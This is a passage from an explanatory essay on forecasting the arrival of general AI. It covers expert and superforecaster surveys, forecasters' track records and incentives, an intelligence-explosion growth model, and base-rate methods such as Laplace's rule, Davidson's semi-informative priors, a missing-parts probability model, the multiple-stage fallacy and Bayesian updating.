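The 2042 figure also comes from averaging individual forecasts, so it may not match what any one researcher expects. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the method used for the previous survey. Half the participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If one researcher sees a 90% chance by 2042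 and another sees 10%, the average is 50%, although neither of them gave that probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgment calls.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel new questions every month or so. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. To count as general AI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that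 such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The 2050 date in that result applies only if general AI arrives this century, though people will quote it as "experts expect general AI in 2050". The experts put the chance of arrival this century at 80%, and half of that is 40%, so their overall chance of general AI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two medians. Requiring most panellists to agree that general AI has arrived also pushes the date later, since a disputed arrival like GPT-6 Astra's wouldn't count.

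A smaller survey of 103 researchers, run by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, gave very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews defined general AI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

| Survey | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
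| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | better than the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | about 40% by 2050 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists, and another 44% expect it within five years |

The Cybernews definition is by far the easiest of the three to meet, which probably explains much of the difference. Even if the sample of 103 people were random, the figures would be uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way.

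The Cybernews survey is still useful because researchers answered a direct question about the remaining step. About 52% thought general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be. If nobody who said general AI already exists also said it needs a breakthrough, then at least 18% of all the researchers think a breakthrough is needed and expect general AI within five years. So Hassabis is not the only one who thinks an idea is missing but expects general AI soon. The survey results don't show why these people expect the breakthrough so soon.

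### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey since 2022 it has been more than fifty years later.

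| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the first date. The survey paper has no firm explanation for the large gap, but it suggests that differences in the definitions and questions contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of writing and programming, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, plumbers and priests. Respondents may also think about how long employers would take to replace their staff, although they were asked to consider only what would be feasible.

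A writer can accurately quote the same survey as giving 2042 or 2098, depending on whether they want general AI to sound close or distant. The dates differ by decades because of a change in wording that shouldn't affect them, so a survey of this kind can't support a precise date. People describing the survey also mix up its definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe the first question as asking when machines could carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar than doing every task.

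Interviews can reveal that experts interpret a question in unexpected ways, which a multiple-choice survey asking only for a year would miss. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives the example of two AI researchers who answered a question about machines "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs.

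The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its own wording. In 2025 it asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. But panellists couldn't answer "none of these", so someone who expected a world slightly closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" would choose "rapid" without expecting the novels or the cures. The Institute corrected its description after a reader objected.

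### Forecasts that were too slow, and forecasts that were too fast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks their forecasts on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

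Their largest miss was in mathematics, where AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. One such surprise proves little, for the same reason that Fermi's 10% wasn't necessarily a bad forecast, but it does mean that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI.

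The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has the same tendency. Its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, and cites GPT-5.2, which came out after the survey closed. This is unusually good evidence because the Institute is criticising its own panel.

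Another group did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the volunteers who made predictions for 2025 as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. This record gives them some credibility on next year's benchmark scores, but it only weakly supports the 2030 date, which also depends on whether high scores lead to general ability.

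Recent forecasts have also been too early. Armstrong and Sotala cite Hall's 2011 prediction that AIs would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions within a decade, which had not happened by 2021. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was once January 2026. *AI 2027* overestimated the length of tasks that models could do by late 2026. Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026 has only weeks left to come true.

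Forecasters have tended to predict high scores on software-marked tests too late, and to predict machines taking over whole jobs or meeting broad definitions too early. These errors concern different things, so they don't cancel out. The list of forecasts is short and isn't a random sample, but the same difference showed up between METR's tasks and OpenAI's own research work. It is reasonable to move a forecast about a benchmark earlier, but there is less reason to do so for a forecast about general AI.

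In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for machines doing every task was 2061, and each of the next three surveys gave an earlier date. A forecaster who already uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. If you can predict that the next survey will give an earlier date, you have a reason to use an earlier date now. Three revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and the participants changed each time, but 2042 is probably later than the date the same population would give today.

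### Who is speaking

People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to make a career of it. In 2015 AI Impacts guessed that this selection for optimism makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and that using voluntary public statements instead of surveys shifts it by less than a decade. Both figures are guesses, but Armstrong's recount supports their direction.

Selection can also bias a survey in the other direction. A survey of authors at academic conferences misses many people at the companies with the best systems, and their views differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could set off explosive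 growth by improving itself.

Company staff may be less sceptical because they have seen unreleased models, because optimists go to work there, or because they own shares. One way to separate these explanations is to ask insiders and outsiders what the best public models will be able to do in six months. Insiders who are relying on private knowledge should be clearly more accurate, because most of what they have seen will be public by then. If they do no better than outsiders, there is little reason to trust their five-year forecasts more.

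Company leaders have a financial reason to name early dates, because investors buy shares based on what they expect the companies to do next. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Sceptics have interests too. Some, like Rich Sutton, have their own companies, and a professor who has spent years on a rival approach has a reason to reject the claim that it is unnecessary. Groups that warn about AI get more attention and donations when the danger seems close.

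Looking for statements that go against a chief executive's interest is more useful than adjusting their forecast by a fixed number of years. The adjustment makes no sense because knowing that someone has an interest doesn't tell us how wrong they are. Within days of a launch that welcomed everyone to the AGI era, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't quite there, and that remark is better evidence than the launch slogan.

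### A forecast with 22 names on it

The most eminent group to address the subject in 2026 published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) in September. Its 22 members include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who developed much of the theory behind today's systems, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Four of the 22 list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation. The group writes that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They add that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

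According to a note in the paper, the mid-2028 date is based on METR's time horizons and assumes that they keep doubling about every three months. So these are not 22 separate forecasts, and the date is no more reliable than that trend. A three-month project takes about 500 hours, which is five doublings from the 16 hours METR measured in March 2026. At the paper's pace, that would take 15 months, until mid-2027, a year earlier than the paper's date. If we start instead from OpenAI's real research tasks, where the 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours in October and doubled every five months, the date is early 2030.

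The paper also gives a calculation of what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. It measures the quality of AI software by a number $A$. If the amount of research labour grows in proportion to $A$, then

$$\text{growth rate of } A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $\lambda$ is how much extra labour speeds up progress and $\beta$ is how much harder new ideas get to find. Using averages from an earlier study, 1.40 and 1.01, each doubling of $A$ takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

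Chan and colleagues show their working, so readers can test it. The underlying estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ are very uncertain, and for two of the three research fields studied, the plausible range includes values below 1. With a $\lambda$ of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and nine of them take more than six years. In the paper's own case, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, although training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with possible shortages of computing power and data, and say that repeatedly improving one model after its initial training might get around the long training time. They also say that productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed to start such an explosion, and that the companies hold much of the data needed to judge the question.

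None of this predicts when general AI will arrive. According to the paper, AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. The paper gives good reasons to take fast progress seriously, and its list of authors shows that people with nothing to sell share the concern. It supports Hassabis's forecast of two to three years only if automated research would quickly supply whatever is still missing.

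### Using a forecast

Before comparing two forecasts, it helps to know how each person defines general AI and whether they think it has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving by the date they give. The averaged answers in the 2023 survey put the chance of machines doing every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so a person could honestly cite either year.

The next step is to ask for the forecaster's reasons and judge them without considering who gave them. Armstrong and Sotala recommend imagining that someone else had made the same prediction. If a student had said that general AI was two to three years away because agents are improving and a drug-discovery company is doing well, most people would want to hear more. Hassabis's experience justifies some extra trust, but it can't replace reasons.

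Armstrong and Sotala think people are fairly good at estimating how long hard work will take but poor at predicting insights. An expert's forecast therefore deserves more weight when most of the remaining work is engineering. If progress still depends on a discovery, even an excellent engineer may have little advantage over an informed outsider in predicting when it will come.

A track record helps only if the earlier forecasts were about similar things and somebody wrote them down. Hassabis built AlphaFold sooner than most people thought possible, which is some evidence of good judgment about research. His forecasts for general AI can't be checked yet, apart from his vague 2023 forecast of "just a few years". In October he said he was "updating nearer and nearer". If he expects to keep moving his date earlier, he should already be giving an earlier one. If he doesn't, the remark is only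 about how his view has changed so far.

Finally, it helps to know what would change the forecaster's mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that, in the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. They would raise that to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Readers can watch for that result, and can see that even then the superforecasters would think the acceleration unlikely. The AI Futures Project also publishes its revisions over time, with the reasons for them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it said that its dates had become only slightly earlier although its model had improved noticeably.

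We could ask Hassabis whether he would change his date if the leading models still couldn't learn a new job and keep the skill by the end of 2027. If he wouldn't, either he doesn't think general AI needs continual learning or he expects continual learning to arrive in the last year before that date. We would learn more from either answer than from another change in his date.

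## Combining the findings into a probability

Before we can revise an estimate, we need one to start from, and it should ignore every detail of present systems.

### Laplace's rule of succession

People have been trying to build general AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. If we set aside the claims that it arrived in 2026, that makes 70 years without success. In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning such a record into a probability. He was asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it always has.

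His rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0% to 100% counts as equally likely. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is the share of successes we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 70 failures it is 1/72, or 1.4%. If the next year fails too, it drops to 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

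$$\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\dots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{71}{81}$$

because the numbers in between cancel. The chance of general AI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. Within five years it is 5/76, or about 7%.

Laplace's rule of succession gives new projects far too high a chance of success. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that the rule implies general AI had, in 1956, a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years. According to *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the rule assumes we have no reason to think some rates of success more likely than others. But ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, which is a reason to think low rates more likely.

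The length of a trial also affects the answer. Switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the chance for the first ten years from 91% to 99%. The difference is much smaller after 70 years, when yearly trials give 12.3% for the next decade and monthly trials give 12.5%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that makes the answer independent of trial length, which gives 10/80, or 12.5%.

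### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined general AI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A prior is a probability held before looking at a particular body of evidence. Davidson called his priors "semi-informative" because they use common sense and the history of technology but nothing about how AI systems work or what they can do.

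Davidson's main change to Laplace's rule was to lower the chance of success on the first trial. In the version he mostly used, if that chance is $1/N$, the chance on the next trial after $n$ failures is $1/(N+n)$. In Laplace's rule, $N$ is 2. Davidson's central choice was 300, which gives general AI, as of 1956, an even chance of arriving within 299 years. With that choice, the chance that it arrives in the ten years after 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

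He based the choice on four comparisons:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but he had picked them from successes. Allowing for that, he thought a 25% chance of success within 100 years was a conservative estimate, which gives 1/300.
- Technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If the same method predicts a new technological revolution every few years, the first-trial probability is too high. He put the limit at about 1/100.
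- Inventions that transformed work and society. These are so rare that the chance of any particular one should be below about 1/130 a year.
- Famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians settle at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He considered this the least relevant comparison.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since the Dartmouth proposal asked for ten people and the field now has many thousands. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by all AI researchers as a trial. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. At those rates, one year of AI research contains about as many trials as two and a half years of American research in general. Counting this way adds past failures as well as future chances, and on balance it roughly doubles his central estimate.

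In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, so the result depends on forecasts of spending. On his conservative forecast, the largest run would grow about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. GPT-3, the largest in 2020, took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, and GPT-4, released in early 2023, is thought to have taken nearly 70 times as many. Because each trial is a percentage increase, more than half of the trials in that forecast had already happened within three years. A boom in computing therefore makes early success more likely, but if general AI doesn't arrive during the boom, fewer of the forecast trials remain for later years.

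| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He put the chance of general AI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. To get this, he combined the three kinds of trial, added a 10% chance that general AI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had assigned a high probability to success by 2020. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without general AI, which it did by his definition.

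### How much the inputs decide

One objection is that someone can get almost any answer by choosing the trials and the starting year, and this is largely true of Laplace's rule. In Davidson's 2020 calculations, starting in 1956 gives a 20% chance of general AI by 2036, while starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 43%. Treating each year of one researcher's work as a trial gives 71%.

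Davidson replies that the starting year matters little once the first-trial probability is realistic. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the result only from 4.2% to 4.8%. The change is small because someone who already expected a long wait doesn't learn much from a few more decades of failure.

But the result then depends mostly on the first-trial probability. If each trial is a calendar year, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of general AI by 2036, while 1/3000 gives 0.5%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a sympathetic explanation of the method, says the choice of comparisons greatly affects the conclusions. A commenter on the article's LessWrong version called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" at general AI isn't a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability.

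The objection is a good reason not to care whether the figure is 3% or 8%. The exercise is still useful, because even the generous versions give a fairly low chance of general AI in the next few years. Anyone who thinks it is likely by 2030 must therefore get most of that confidence from evidence about present systems. But seventy years of failure alone can't justify a chance close to zero, unless we already thought in 1956 that the task would take many centuries.

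### A model of the missing parts

The next estimate uses what we know about present systems. Suppose that a certain number of parts are missing, and that researchers have a 20% chance each year of solving each one, whatever happens with the others. The chance of solving a given part within five years is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. For $k$ parts, the chance of solving all of them is

$$(1-0.8^5)^k$$

| Missing parts | Chance of solving all within five years |
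|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 14% |

Nobody knows how many parts are missing, so we can give each number a weight. With 0.3 on one part, 0.3 on two and 0.4 on five, the overall chance is

$$0.3\times67\%+0.3\times45\%+0.4\times14\%\approx39\%$$

Every input is illustrative, including the 20%, the weights and the assumption that the parts are equally hard. With an annual chance of 10%, the result falls to 18%, and with 30% it rises to 62%. The model is mainly useful for showing which disagreements matter.

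The calculation can also show what a forecast assumes. In April Hassabis thought one or two things might be missing. If we weight those possibilities equally and keep the 20% yearly chance for each part, the chance of solving everything is 56% within five years but only 36% within three. For even odds within three years, the upper end of his October range, each part needs about a 27% chance a year. We can then ask him why he expects discoveries to come that fast, which is easier to discuss than a date alone.

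Someone who believes that scaling is enough would give some weight to the possibility that no parts are missing. If we give that possibility a weight of 0.2 and reduce the other weights proportionally, the probability rises from 39% to 51%, provided that the remaining engineering takes less than five years.

The assumption that the parts are independent makes a large difference too. If one idea would solve all of them, the chance is 67% however many there are. At the other extreme, each part might have to wait for the one before, for example if nobody can test long-term planning properly until a system remembers what it did last month. The table's figures for that case are based on at most one solution a year. The table also shows the chance if joining the finished parts takes two more years, which leaves only three for finding the solutions.

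| Assumption | 1 part | 2 parts | 5 parts | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent parts | 67% | 45% | 14% | 39% |
| one idea solves everything | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| parts solved in order | 67% | 26% | 0.03% | 28% |
| independent parts, then two years of joining | 49% | 24% | 3% | 23% |
| parts solved in order, then two years of joining | 49% | 10% | 0% | 18% |

So the same list of missing parts and the same annual chance can give a probability anywhere from 18% to 67%. People who agree on what is missing may still disagree this much because they differ on how the parts depend on one another.

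Not knowing how hard the problems are creates a milder dependence between the parts, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the problems are equally likely to be all fairly easy, with a 30% chance a year of solving each, or all fairly hard, with a 10% chance. Solving one part would then suggest that the others are easier than we feared, so we can't treat them as independent. The chance of solving all five within five years is about 21%, compared with 14% if we knew that each had the average chance of 20% a year.

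The 39% is far above the starting estimates, so we should check whether the evidence supports the increase. Laplace's rule gave 7% for five years, or odds of about 1 to 14. Odds for 39% are about 1 to 1.5, roughly nine times as high. To justify that increase, the evidence about present systems would have to be about nine times as likely if general AI is less than five years away as if it isn't. That seems possible, given how broad these systems are and how fast they have improved. Starting from Davidson's 1/300 with calendar years, the evidence would have to be nearly 50 times as likely. That is much harder to defend, because the same systems could exist even if lasting learning takes another 20 years.

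### Parts that nobody has listed

A model of missing parts can only include the parts that someone has thought of. Minsky's 1967 list omitted common sense, and continual learning turned out to be several problems once researchers looked at it closely. If we add a 50% chance that one more equally difficult part is missing, the probability falls from 39% to 33%. It falls further if researchers discover that part only after the others work.

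Davidson allowed for unknown parts without listing them by treating general AI as a combination of several achievements, with no assumption about how many were already complete. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years unchanged, since the history of other technologies already includes their unexpected obstacles. With the first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. The chance rose because a project with many parts is very unlikely to succeed in its first years, so more of the probability falls later.

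The result is completely different if we assume that particular parts are still missing and have nothing to do with one another. Using Laplace's rule for each part, and counting 64 years of failure on each, Davidson got these chances by 2036:

| Parts known to be missing in 2020 | Chance of solving all by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

He warned that this independence is an aggressive assumption. It means that even if researchers had solved 997 parts out of 1,000, the estimated chance of solving each of the last three would not change. Real researchers would take those successes as evidence that they had become good at solving such problems.

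### Multiplying too many steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny number. The standard example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2%, but he won the nomination.

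Yudkowsky argues that people avoid high probabilities because they have learned to fear overconfidence. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that by late March 2016, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of winning at the convention. Either figure might have sounded overconfident on its own. But someone who refuses to use such figures can drive "the apparent probability of anything" towards zero by adding stages. The article adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more of them.

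Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step such as "the new memory method also works in robots" has an 80% or a 95% chance, yet the choice changes the conclusion from unlikely to likely.

Some forecasters reply that multiplying is not a fallacy. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Good forecasters often use this method because it makes them say where they expect trouble. If people could dismiss any argument with many steps by naming the fallacy, nobody could show that a plan was fragile.

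This reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify most of the estimates Yudkowsky has in mind. In those estimates, the later probabilities usually aren't conditional on the earlier successes. Suppose ten steps each look 80% likely today. If the first three succeed, we have learned that the approach works better than we feared, and the remaining seven might each be 95% likely. The probability that all ten succeed is then about 36%, not 11%. A list of steps also describes only one route, and researchers who get stuck may find another.

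Adding up routes can cause the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone can make an event look almost certain by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the chance of each. For example, adding the chances of ten routes to general AI, at 15% each, gives 150%, which is impossible. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 80%. If all ten are versions of the same idea, that chance may be little more than 15%.

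We can catch both errors more easily if we also estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly, before multiplying anything. If that estimate is far from the calculated one, we can look for steps that share a cause, probabilities that ignore earlier successes, and routes that differ only in name. We can also merge two steps into one and estimate its probability. If the result is much higher than the product of the two original probabilities, at least one of them was too low.

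### Revising the estimate when someone solves a part

Suppose continual learning is one of the missing parts, researchers solve it within a year, and we have no news yet about the others. To see how much this should change the 39%, imagine 10,000 futures that follow the simple model with independent parts. In 2,000 of them, researchers solve continual learning in the first year.

| Parts missing at the start | Futures where continual learning is solved in year one | Chance of solving the rest within the five years | Futures where everything is solved |
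|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 100% | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 67% | 403 |
| 5 | 800 | 20% | 163 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,166 |

The new estimate is 1,166 out of 2,000, or 58%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability, gives the same answer. Early success with continual learning happens in 29.7% of the futures where all the parts are solved in time and in 13.7% of the others, so it is 2.17 times as likely in the first group. We multiply the original odds by that ratio:

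$$\frac{0.39}{0.61}\times2.17\approx1.4$$

Odds of 1.4 to 1 are a probability of 58%.

We must also revise the estimate when the year ends without a solution, as it does in the other 8,000 futures. The chance of finishing by the original deadline then falls to 34%. The two results average 39% when weighted by how often they occur, so a forecaster who only ever moves the date closer will become too optimistic.

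An announced solution should raise the estimate less than a confirmed one, because some announcements turn out to be wrong or narrower than they sound. Suppose a solution leads to a convincing announcement 90% of the time, and a convincing but mistaken announcement appears in 20% of the years without a solution. After an announcement, there is then a 53% chance that the problem has been solved, and the estimate for general AI rises from 39% to 47%. It should rise to 58% only after outsiders have confirmed the result.

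We also need to check whether solving continual learning has exposed a new problem. If it has exposed another part of the same difficulty, with four years left to solve it, the probability drops from 58% to 34%, the same as if nobody had solved continual learning that year.
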